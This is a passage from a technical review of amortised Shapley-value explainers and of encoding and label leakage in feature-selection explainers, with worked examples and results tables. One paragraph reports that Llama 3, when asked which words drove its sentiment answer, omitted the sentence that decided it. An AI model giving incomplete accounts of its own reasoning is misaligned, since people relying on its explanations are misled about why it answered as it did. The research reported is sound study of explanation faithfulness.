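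The true Shapley values would do worse on this set, with a squared difference of 1. They do better only on average over all the sets, so training needs many sets per input. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues drew 32 to 64 sets per input and paired each with its complement, which made the training signal less noisy.

They prove that the network with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values if there is enough data and the network is flexible enough to represent them. The second condition can fail. *GRAIL* (2026) trains a FastSHAP-style explainer for time series using a convolutional network, which treats every position alike. Without an extra input giving the position, the network learned to output only the average attribution.

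The proof also needs the correction in step 3. On census data, the average distance from the true values was 0.023 with the correction during both training and use, 0.041 with it only during use, and 0.050 without it. Yet Jethani and colleagues left the correction out of their image experiments. In the running example, the best possible explainer without the correction would output (2.6, 0.6, 0.6), which adds up to 3.8. Each number is too low by 0.4. The shift is always equal across features because the weights depend only on the size of a set, so the ranking doesn't change and inclusion and exclusion tests can't detect the shift.

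### The surrogate model

FastSHAP works with any value function, but by default it uses a surrogate model, a second network trained on inputs with random features masked to reproduce the explained model's output for the full input. Covert and colleagues showed in *Explaining by Removing* that a perfect surrogate outputs the explained model's average output over all cases that agree with the visible features, which is conditional sampling. In the earlier dataset where x₃ always equals x₂, a perfect surrogate that sees only x₂ = 1 would output 3.5.

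The surrogate saves time because a single run replaces an average over many sampled inputs. But the explainer then learns the Shapley values of the surrogate instead of those of the model. If the surrogate imitates the model badly, even a perfectly trained explainer will describe the wrong function, and the error will not show up in the explainer's loss.

### Three different scores

Researchers score amortised explainers on accuracy, on retrospective tests and on speed.

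Accuracy here is measured by the distance from the Shapley values that a slow estimator reaches after a very large number of model runs. For example, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) checked explainers for eight versions of the Shapley value this way before showing them to fraud analysts. A small distance shows that the network learned the function it was trained on, but not that Shapley values were the right thing to compute.

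Exact Shapley values don't always give the best inclusion and exclusion areas, so a better area doesn't always mean a more accurate Shapley estimate. Take f = 3x₁ + 7x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The Shapley values are (3, 3.5, 3.5), so an exclusion test removes x₂, then x₃, then x₁. The successive outputs are 10, 3, 3 and 0, and the exclusion area is 0.37. Removing x₁ second would give 10, 3, 0 and 0, with a lower, and therefore better, area of 0.27, because x₃ contributes nothing once x₂ is removed.

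Inclusion has the same problem. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, studied linear models with two correlated features and asked which feature alone best recovers the prediction. In every case they examined, exact Shapley values ranked the wrong feature first for a range of inputs, and that range grew as the correlation increased. A less accurate estimate of the Shapley values can therefore score better on inclusion or exclusion than the exact values.

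Speed is the simplest score, but it depends on whether the training time counts.

### FastSHAP's accuracy on tabular data

Jethani and colleagues measured accuracy on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, using KernelSHAP run to convergence as the reference. On three of them, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match the accuracy of a single FastSHAP pass. The best competing method, which samples feature orderings in matched pairs, needed 200 to 500. On the fourth dataset, they compared the methods under three ways of removing features: a surrogate, marginal sampling and a fixed baseline. The competing methods needed at least 200 runs in all three cases, so FastSHAP's advantage doesn't depend on the surrogate.

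This is good evidence that the network learns the function it was trained on. But the datasets are small, and with 12 features, exact calculation takes only 4,096 runs. Saving computation matters most for inputs like images, where Jethani and colleagues couldn't compute a reference.

### FastSHAP's inclusion and exclusion scores on images

For images, they used inclusion and exclusion tests instead. The explained model was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) or Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). Each explainer ranked 196 patches in each of 1,000 images. The label for each image was the class the ResNet-50 predicted, correct or not, so the tests concerned the model rather than the true contents of the photograph.

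A separate evaluation model classified the masked images. Like the surrogate, it had been trained to imitate the explained model on images with random patches hidden. The score was the area under the curve of its agreement with the original labels as patches were removed or restored.

The table includes two versions of KernelSHAP. One fills hidden patches with zeros, and the other, KernelSHAP-S, uses FastSHAP's surrogate. The table also includes GradCAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps with its gradients, and two other gradient methods. The gap is the inclusion area minus the exclusion area. A random ranking has an average gap of zero when both tests hide features in the same way, so the gap measures how far a method beats chance.

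| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Gap | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
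| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion area on both datasets, although its lead over GradCAM on Imagenette was within the margin of error. KernelSHAP-S had the best inclusion area on both. Jethani and colleagues conclude that FastSHAP is the most versatile method because it alone did well on both tests, and the gaps in the scores support that conclusion.

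FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S estimate the Shapley values of the same surrogate, yet one scored better on exclusion and the other on inclusion. Exact estimates would rank the patches identically and get identical scores, so the difference must come from estimation error. We cannot tell from either score which method was closer to the true values.

The shape of the explanations may account for these results. FastSHAP tended to highlight whole objects, while the KernelSHAP explanations were noisy and scattered. Removing a solid block hurts a classifier's performance more than removing scattered pieces, as with Song and colleagues' bird photographs. This would help FastSHAP on exclusion. On inclusion, scattered patches may show the classifier more of the image at once, which would help KernelSHAP-S.

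### Does the evaluation model favour the surrogate?

The evaluation model and the surrogate were trained in almost the same way, so methods built on the surrogate may have had an advantage. The two versions of KernelSHAP allow a rough check because they differ only in how they fill in hidden patches. Switching from zeros to the surrogate raised the gap from 0.14 to 0.32 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.09 to 0.21 on Imagenette.

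The surrogate version may win because it produces better explanations, since zeros make unrealistic images, or because the scorer hides patches in the same way. Covert and colleagues found evidence for the second reason on handwritten digits, where scoring with either a surrogate or zeros favoured explanations based on the same method. So FastSHAP's lead over methods that don't use the surrogate is probably somewhat inflated. This can't account for its differences from KernelSHAP-S, which also uses the surrogate.

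The evaluation model has another weakness. Jethani and colleagues trained it on subsets of the 196 patches drawn with equal probability, but nearly all subsets contain between 40% and 60% of the patches. The model would therefore hardly ever have been trained on an image with 10% or 90% of its patches visible. The curves run from 0% to 100%, so towards both ends the inputs are unfamiliar to the model, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

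### When training pays off

On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP took 693.57 minutes to train and then 0.04 minutes to explain 1,000 images. KernelSHAP needed no training but took 453.69 minutes for the same 1,000 images. The total times are equal when

693.57 + 0.00004n = 0.45369n

which gives n ≈ 1,530 images. On Imagenette, where training took 146.49 minutes and KernelSHAP was slower, the break-even point is only about 135 images.

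GradCAM, a gradient method, needs no training and explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.38 minutes, so FastSHAP would have to explain about two million images to make up for its training time. Speed alone can therefore justify choosing FastSHAP over KernelSHAP, but choosing it over GradCAM has to be justified by the quality of its explanations. These comparisons also assume that the explained model stays the same, because the surrogate and the explainer must be retrained when it changes.

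### Amortisation for text

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) was motivated by the instability of KernelSHAP on text. The researchers used KernelSHAP to explain a classifier of Yelp restaurant reviews several times with different random seeds. With 200 sampled sets of words per review, the rank correlation between two runs was only 0.16. With 8,000 sets it rose to 0.63, but each review took about two minutes. Adding the words in 25 random orders and averaging each word's credit gave a correlation of 0.84 and took about three minutes per review.

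They used this slower method to compute attributions for up to 25,000 reviews, then trained a language model to predict the attributions from the text. Unlike FastSHAP, their approach needs a training set of precomputed attributions. The trained explainer took less than 50 milliseconds per review.

Its accuracy depends on the measure. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, its squared error against the reference was 0.0096, better than the 0.0125 of KernelSHAP with 8,000 sets. But its rank correlation with the reference was 0.42, against 0.74 for KernelSHAP. Yang and colleagues treat rank correlation as the main measure, because people mostly use attributions to find the most important words. (Their squared error for Yelp, 0.0000045, is hard to believe. Two runs of the reference method differed by 0.0066, so even a perfect explainer should miss a single run by about half that.)

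FastSHAP did badly in this comparison, with rank correlations of 0.18 and 0.23. This is weak evidence against it, because memory limits restricted its training to small batches and 32 sets per text.

Yang and colleagues also ran an exclusion test, masking the top 1% to 20% of words. Their explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 200 sets but worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000. It did worse than the latter even though its ranking on Yelp was closer to the reference, with a rank correlation of 0.61 against 0.51.

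One further experiment came closer to testing usefulness. A calibrator, a small extra model that uses attributions to adapt a classifier to new data, was 68.0% accurate with the amortised attributions, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's and 67.3% with constant values in place of attributions. The differences are tiny. The calibrator received the attributions for each new input, so this was not a prospective test.

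### Training on noisy explanations

Accurate explanations for thousands of training inputs take a lot of compute. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that rough explanations are enough if their errors average to zero.

The running example shows why. In any single order of arrival, x₂ gets a credit of either 0 or 2, and neither is its Shapley value. A network trained on many such labels with squared error does best by predicting their average, which is 1. More generally,

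expected error against noisy labels = expected error against true values + variance of the noise

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the left side also minimises the error that matters. Noise only slows training, but bias doesn't average out. If the labels are too high by 0.5 on average, the values the network learns will be too. In the experiments, training on a biased estimator gave poor results.

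Covert and colleagues explained a vision transformer, a type of image network, on Imagenette images, each split into 196 patches. They used KernelSHAP with a million sampled sets as the reference. They trained explainers on labels computed from far fewer sets, in one case just 512, and the explainers' predictions were much more accurate than the labels. The explainers were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 sets, although their labels used about a tenth as many.

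They then gave both approaches the same total computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 sets per image, its default for 196 patches, while the amortised version used 2,257 and the remaining computation went to training. Amortisation had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. FastSHAP's accuracy was similar at equal computation. These results also suggest that the KernelSHAP-S estimates in the 2021 comparison, which used default settings, still differed noticeably from the exact values.

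The explainer also did well on images outside its training set, as measured by how close its attributions were to those of KernelSHAP with a million sets.

### Salvage

*Salvage* (Naouar, Raum and colleagues, 2025) trains an image explainer with a different loss. For each class, the explainer gives every patch two numbers, one for when the patch is visible and one for when it is hidden. For a masked image, the method adds up the number that applies to each patch and converts the class totals into probabilities. Training brings these probabilities close to the classifier's output for the same masked image. A patch's attribution is its visible number minus its hidden number. FastSHAP's proof relies on least squares, so it doesn't guarantee that these attributions are exact Shapley values.

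Naouar and colleagues' main score was the gap between the inclusion and exclusion areas, on a scale of 0 to 100. They didn't measure the distance from reference values. They compared Salvage with ten other methods, including ViT-Shapley, which applies FastSHAP's loss to vision transformers. On Imagenette, Salvage scored 51.3, ViT-Shapley 40.3 and a random ranking 0.

Salvage's whole lead came from exclusion, where its area was 47.1 against 58.4 for ViT-Shapley. On inclusion it was slightly behind, with 98.4 against 98.7, but even a random ranking scored 95.1. The classifier had been fine-tuned on masked images and could recognise most objects from a few random patches, so the inclusion test could barely distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

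Because these areas depend only on the ranking of the patches, Naouar and colleagues added a version that draws patches at random, favouring those with higher attributions. This score also depends on the relative sizes of the attributions, but not on their overall scale. Salvage again scored higher, with 14.9 against 6.2 for ViT-Shapley.

They also propose "classifying by explaining". For an unmasked image, they add up each class's visible numbers across all patches and choose the class with the highest total. This classified 98.88% of Imagenette images correctly, compared with 99.64% for the original classifier. Using the explainer as the classifier removes any mismatch between the two. When they were separate, Salvage and the original classifier gave different answers for 9.5% of images in MURA, a collection of X-rays.

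ViT-Shapley's explainer classified only 0.05% of Imagenette images correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Naouar and colleagues attribute this to the sum correction, which during training replaces the total of the attributions with a total taken from the classifier. Adding 100 to every attribution for one class would not change the loss, so training does not teach the network the right total. The result shows that an explainer can rank patches far better than chance without being able to predict the model's output. It is not evidence that ViT-Shapley's corrected attributions are bad.

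Salvage can predict the output, but this doesn't make its explanations easy to understand. They show how much each patch added to the total, but not how a deep network computed those amounts from the whole image.

### OperatorSHAP

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends FastSHAP's loss to neural operators, which are networks that predict the behaviour of physical systems, such as air flowing past a cylinder. FastSHAP needs a fixed list of features, but neural operators accept measurements on any grid of points. So OperatorSHAP outputs a density over space, and a region's attribution is the total density inside it.

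Stiller and colleagues compare the results with reference attributions from up to 300,000 model runs. They also report a score called faithfulness, which is the share of the variation in v(S) across 10,000 random sets of grid points that the sums of the attributions explain. This score is close to the loss that OperatorSHAP minimises in training, so a good score partly reflects successful training.

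For a model of shallow water on 64 grid points, OperatorSHAP's attributions were almost exactly right as Shapley values, with a median correlation of 0.996 with the reference. However, they explained a median of only 57% of the variation across masked copies of the input, compared with 55% for KernelSHAP. Exact Shapley values have the same limitation. In the running example, (3, 1, 1) explains 63% of the variation across the six sets, and the rest comes from the product x₂x₃.

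Some physical equations have known solutions, so attributions can be checked against them without an estimator. When a substance drifts at constant speed, the amount at a given point depends only on the amount at one point upstream. OperatorSHAP gave credit to that upstream point but put its largest spike at the query point. Stiller and colleagues say the explained model causes the spike by passing the local value straight to its output. If they are right, the attribution describes the model correctly even though it doesn't match the physics.

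OperatorSHAP takes less total computation than the method it replaces only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that few users outside industry will need that many explanations of a model that doesn't change.

### Predicting explanations and predicting outputs

| Estimator | Distance from reference values | Inclusion or exclusion | Other scores |
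|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, 2021 | Yes, on tabular data | Yes, on images | Run-time |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Exclusion | Run-time, calibration |
| Stochastic amortisation, 2024 | Yes | No | Error at equal computation |
| Salvage, 2025 | No | Yes | Accuracy as a classifier, overlap with human outlines |
| OperatorSHAP, 2026 | Yes | No | Variation explained on masked copies, run-time |

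None of these scores is prospective in the sense used here. *BONES* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2024), a software benchmark for neural Shapley estimators, offers distances from reference values, run-times, and inclusion and exclusion areas, none of which is prospective either.

Several of the studies show that amortised explainers produce accurate attributions for inputs that weren't in their training data. But the explainer receives the whole new input before it produces any attributions. If it uses the sum correction, it also needs the model's output for that input, so it copies the attributions' total from the model rather than predicting it. Salvage does predict the class of a new image, but it does so by running its network on that image, not by using anything a person could learn from its explanations of earlier images.

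Suppose that an explainer is perfect, and that an observer sees its attributions for the input (1, 1, 1), which are (3, 1, 1), again with a baseline of zeros. The model could be f = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃, but it could also be g = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which has the same Shapley values at this input. For the new input (1, 1, 0), f outputs 3 and g outputs 4. The explainer would correctly give (3, 0, 0) for f and (3, 1, 0) for g. The observer, who has only the explanation of (1, 1, 1), can't tell whether the output will be 3 or 4.

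## When the choice of features reveals the prediction

An explainer that has seen the whole input can convey the prediction through its choice of which features to show, which researchers call encoding. In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), an explainer shows one character from each text, a full stop if the classifier predicted positive and a comma if it predicted negative. Anyone who knows this code can recover every prediction, although the punctuation has nothing to do with the classifier's reasons.

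### How a selector and a predictor learn a code

Nobody has to design such a code, because networks can learn one in training. L2X and INVASE are amortised explainers that select a set of features instead of giving each feature a number. Each consists of two networks. The selector takes the full input and chooses which features to show. The predictor receives only those features, with the rest masked, and outputs a probability for each class. Engineers train the two together to maximise

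E[ log q(y | shown features) − λ · (number of features shown) ]

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label y, and λ is a penalty per feature. INVASE uses this penalty, while L2X fixes the number of features in advance. A high value is supposed to mean that the selector has found the features that matter.

High accuracy on the selected features can mean that the selector has done the classification itself. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let it show the predictor only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor was 96.0% accurate, close to the 97.8% of a network that saw whole images. The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to identify a digit, so the predictor relies on the pixel's position. The selector classifies the image as, say, a 7 and shows a pixel at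 a position that the predictor has learned to associate with 7.

Jethani and colleagues prove two lemmas about this kind of joint training. They show in one that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best possible selector shows at most one feature per input. With D features, there are D + 1 ways to show at most one, which is enough to give each class its own signal. The predictor can then identify the class with certainty. No other solution predicts better, and showing more features only increases the penalty.

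A similar argument applies when labels are uncertain. There are 307,721 ways to show at most two of 784 pixels, and each can encode a different set of class probabilities. These results describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. In the MNIST experiment, INVASE mostly showed the same pixels whatever the digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation.

The other lemma applies when the label comes from a decision tree with a different set of features at each leaf. The best selector then leaves out any feature used only for branching. For patients with chest pain, for example, a blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured. Heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death if the result is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be better if it is normal. A jointly trained selector can use the troponin result to choose the relevant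 image and show only that image. The image the predictor receives reveals which case applies, so the predictor does just as well without the troponin result. Leaving the result out also avoids the penalty for selecting another feature, but a doctor reading the explanations would not learn that troponin mattered.

### Why tests can miss the code

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example in which the features a, b and c are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 90%. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 90%. An explainer shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c.

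Suppose the explainer shows a = 1. Given only this value, the label has a 70% chance of being 1, because a matches the label 90% of the time when c = 1 and 50% of the time when c = 0. But someone who knows how the explainer chooses features can infer from its choice of a that c = 1, which raises the chance to 90%.

An inclusion test that uses the jointly trained predictor rewards this extra information, since the predictor has learned the code. Retraining doesn't solve the problem, because a new classifier trained on the selected features, with the rest masked, can learn the code from its training data. The version of retraining that Cai and colleagues prefer has this weakness in principle.

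ROAR, which removes the selected features before retraining, detects only some codes. If a pixel's position encodes the digit, removing the pixel leaves a gap in the same position, so the new classifier stays accurate and the explanation scores badly. In the coin example, however, removing the one relevant bit leaves nothing that predicts the label. The new classifier can only guess, so ROAR gives the explanation the best possible score even though the explanation omits c. Puli and colleagues found both outcomes in an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs. ROAR gave a position code a score of 0.51, below the best explanation's 0.69, but it also gave two subtler codes 0.69.

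None of these codes helps a reader predict the model's output on another input. The selector chooses the single MNIST pixel only after processing the new image, so the reader doesn't have it in a prospective test. In the coin example, a reader could infer from earlier explanations that a and b both matter, but not which to follow when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. With only three bits, an observer who also had the complete earlier inputs could easily notice that the explanation shows a exactly when c = 1. With 784 pixels, the observer would have to work out the selector's own classification rule, and the explanations don't identify the pixels it used.

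### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues score explanations with a separate evaluation model, EVAL-X. They train it to predict labels from inputs in which every feature has a 50% chance of being masked. Because the masks don't depend on the input, EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from which features are visible. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it outputs the true probability of the label given the visible values. In the coin example, it outputs 70% when given only a = 1.

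A check of EVAL-X on artificial datasets with 11 features compared it with separate models, one trained for each of the 2,048 possible sets of visible features. EVAL-X's scores were 0.001 to 0.027 lower, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking of the explainers hardly changed.

REAL-X is an explainer built on the same idea. Its predictor learns from random masks, and its selector learns to choose features from which this predictor does well, with a penalty for each feature. The predictor never adapts to the selector. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues also trained BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but trains both networks jointly. For each method, they used the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model that saw everything. The results on MNIST were:

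| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about what guessing would achieve. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because it isolates the effect of joint training. The exact figure for L2X is less informative because EVAL-X, like the evaluation model in the FastSHAP image tests, had hardly ever trained on images with so few visible pixels. The rule for choosing settings also favoured small selections, so L2X showed only one pixel, and it might have done better under EVAL-X with more.

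In the artificial datasets, the sign of the eleventh feature decided which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected this feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. But REAL-X was less selective than INVASE. On one dataset, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

The last experiment used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate on the same selections. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The ranking supports the plausibility of REAL-X's selections, but the radiologists couldn't see which regions the classifier used.

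REAL-X also scores well under EVAL-X partly because its selector trains against a model of the same kind. EVAL-X as described here learns from true labels, so, like ROAR, it doesn't test which features a particular model uses. To test that, researchers have to train EVAL-X on the model's outputs, as in the FastSHAP image tests.

### Encoding without joint training

Separate training prevents the predictor from learning a code, but it doesn't prevent the selector from using hidden features to make its choice. Puli and colleagues show this with a general definition of encoding. Let v be a set of features, x_v their values, and E the event that the explainer selects exactly that set. The explanation encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

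P(y | x_v, E) ≠ P(y | x_v)

An explainer encodes if knowing that it chose certain features changes the probability of the label even after one has seen their values. In the coin example, the probability is 70% given the values alone and 90% once the choice is also known. An explainer that always shows the same features can't encode, because its choice carries no information. An explainer that shows c along with a or b can't encode either, because the reader can see why it chose a or b.

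Puli and colleagues use this definition to ask which tests detect encoding. They call a test a weak detector if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one. They prove that ROAR is neither and that EVAL-X is only a weak detector. Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

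STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · I(E; y | x_v)

The last term is the average mutual information between the choice of features and the label, given the values shown. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues set α to 20. For the coin example, with the EVAL-X score as the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the scores work out as follows:

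| Features shown | EVAL-X score | Penalty | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | −0.441 | 2.035 | −2.476 |
| always a | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| always c | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

EVAL-X gives the full explanation the highest score. But if the explainer may show only one feature, the encoding explanation in the second row scores highest. REAL-X's selector is trained to maximise nearly the same score, so it favours the same explanation. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a simulation, it followed this pattern on at least 80% of inputs. In the cat-and-dog experiment, the colour of one patch decided which of two animal pictures determined the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the relevant animal and left out the colour in every case. A tight limit on the number of features is therefore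 enough to make an explainer leave out branching features, even without joint training.

STRIPE-X has drawbacks too. It rates "always c" above the encoding explanation, although c alone carries no information about the label and the encoding explanation always includes the relevant bit. STRIPE-X is proven to be a strong detector only if α is large enough, and how large depends on the explanation. For example, α = 20 may be too small to detect a code that conveys very little information. In practice, researchers also have to estimate the penalty with another trained model, and a large α magnifies any error in that estimate.

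Language models can also produce explanations that encode. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked it for the sentiment about the movie and for every word that had influenced its choice. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the second sentence, which determined whether that adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that an uninformative explanation gets if it doesn't encode.

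Hsia and colleagues built a deliberately crude explainer to try to defeat EVAL-X. It takes a film-review classifier's prediction and shows the words in the review that are most typical of that class in the training data. It has no other access to the classifier. EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate with ten words shown and 92.4% accurate with 100, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so EVAL-X did not detect the explainer in either case. It did detect the explainer when only one word was shown, as accuracy fell to 61.5%. But with access to EVAL-X itself, Hsia and colleagues could search each review for one word that produced the label they wanted.

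These words do predict the label, as their high EVAL-X score indicates, but the classifier may still have relied on other words.

Hsia and colleagues also inflated comprehensiveness and sufficiency by changing the model but not its explanations. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was an original review, only the words the explainer selected, or the review without those words. For original reviews, the new model returned the old model's prediction. For the others, it returned whatever probability would improve the score. The comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even that of random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 of LIME on the unmodified model. This trick requires training the detector on the explainer's selections so that it can recognise them.

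### Label leakage

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) describe a related problem, label leakage, in *Don't be fooled*. It affects ordinary attribution methods, even without joint training. Most methods produce a separate attribution for each class. If researchers request the one for the class they know is correct, the explanation contains information about the correct answer.

Suppose a patient has one symptom that suggests pneumonia and one that counts against it. The probability of pneumonia is 80% given only the first symptom, 20% given only the second, and 50% given both. If the scorer computes the attribution for the correct diagnosis, the symptom that supports that diagnosis ranks first. An inclusion test that reveals only the top symptom then gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 80%, whether or not the patient has pneumonia, although the two symptoms together justify only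 50%. The explanation seems to contain more information than the input because the scorer used the correct diagnosis to choose it.

Jethani and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, GradCAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and FastSHAP among the affected methods. With FastSHAP, the leak occurs when someone uses the true label to decide which of its outputs to score. Its training doesn't cause the leak, because it draws classes at random.

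Using the predicted class instead prevents label leakage, because the prediction depends only on the input. Jethani and colleagues prove that such explanations can't outperform the full input on average. The explanations can still mislead about individual cases by leaving out evidence against the predicted class. The FastSHAP image tests used predicted classes, so they avoided label leakage but not this problem.

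Their proposed variants, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, change the value function:

v(S) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With this measure, a feature gets credit for bringing the probabilities of all the classes closer to those for the full input, so each input has only one attribution and there is no class to choose. SHAP-KL computes this attribution separately for each input, while FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce it, as FastSHAP does.

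This removes the leak but also some useful information. In the pneumonia example, if the probability without any symptoms is also 50%, revealing either symptom alone moves the probabilities away from 50%, and adding the other brings them back. Both symptoms get a Shapley value of zero, so the attributions don't show the reader that the symptoms conflict. Jethani and colleagues accept that attributions for a single class are useful when the class is the same for every input, such as when chemists want to know which parts of a molecule help it inhibit bacteria.

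They tested ten methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. When the methods explained the true label, the inclusion curves of many class-based methods rose above the score for the full input on all three datasets. The curves for SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly stayed below that score. Where they rose slightly above it, the excess must come from errors in the evaluation model, since real leakage is impossible for these two methods on average. The excess was larger for the class-based methods, which suggests that leakage explains most of their excess.

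They then repeated the comparison with the predicted class. The inclusion area here is an average log-probability, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinas | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP with a surrogate | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
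| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | failed to train |

The new value function helped on the heart recordings and, for FastSHAP, on the retinas. On the discharge summaries it made no clear difference, and LIME did as well as any method. The retina results may be unreliable, because Puli and colleagues cite that experiment as a case where errors in the evaluation model made partial inputs score higher than full ones. Preventing leakage makes the inclusion score more trustworthy, but it doesn't reliably improve the ranking of features.

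### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tried to measure how far attributions depend on the model's output rather than on how the inputs produce it. They call this dependence explanatory inversion. It concerns methods such as SHAP and LIME, which have no jointly trained selector. Their score combines two quantities:

inversion = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

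They compute R by changing one feature at a time and correlating the change in its attribution with the change in the output. F is the average change in the output from masking each feature, weighted by the attributions. Scores run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

They also altered the test inputs by adding a feature that correlates with the output but played no part in training. In pictures of circles and squares, for example, they added a bright pixel to the corner of every square. In a text task, they inserted an irrelevant word into most sentences of one class. As a remedy, they propose Reproduce-by-Poking, which makes small changes to the input that leave the prediction the same, recomputes the attributions, and shrinks those that vary. For SHAP, the inversion scores in percent were:

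| Model | Original inputs | With the added feature | With the added feature and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on tabular data | 25.7 | 42.3 | 32.6 |
| Image network | 46.4 | 62.8 | 26.7 |
| Text model | 60.9 | 70.8 | 61.6 |

The increases suggest that SHAP credits features that merely accompany the output. Tan and colleagues assume that the added feature has no effect on the model, but a bright pixel can change a network's output even if no training image had one there. Crediting the pixel would then be correct.

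The score is also a poor measure of dependence on the output. For SHAP on the original text inputs, R was only 7.4% and F was 14.2%, so nearly all of the inversion score of 60.9% came from low F. F is low whenever masking single words hardly changes the output, which can happen because several words carry the same information. R has a worse problem, because correct attributions often should change with the output. In f = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, lowering x₁ to 0.5 reduces both the output and the Shapley value of x₁ by 1.5. This change is counted as inversion even though it occurs because the attribution is accurate.

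## Predicting the model from its attributions with a fixed rule

Prospective tests score explanations of old inputs by using them to predict the model's outputs on new ones. If a person or a trained network makes the predictions, the score partly reflects the predictor's skill. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer proposed a fixed rule that removes this influence. The rule makes each prediction by adding up effects read off curves.

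### From attributions to curves

The rule needs one curve per feature. Two older explanation methods produce such curves directly:

- Partial dependence (PDP) sets a feature to a chosen value in every row of a data sample, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model on all the rows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values gives the curve.
- Accumulated local effects (ALE) divides the feature's range into short intervals. For the rows in each interval, it measures how much the output changes when the feature moves from one end of the interval to the other. It averages these changes within each interval and adds them up along the range.

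SHAP and LIME explain single inputs, so their results have to be converted. LIME's linear model gives each feature a slope. Selbæk and Hammer multiply the slope by the distance between the feature's value and its average, which gives a contribution comparable to a Shapley value. They then treat both methods alike:

1. Compute attributions for a set of training inputs.
2. For each feature, sort these inputs by the feature's value and divide them into 20 groups of roughly equal size.
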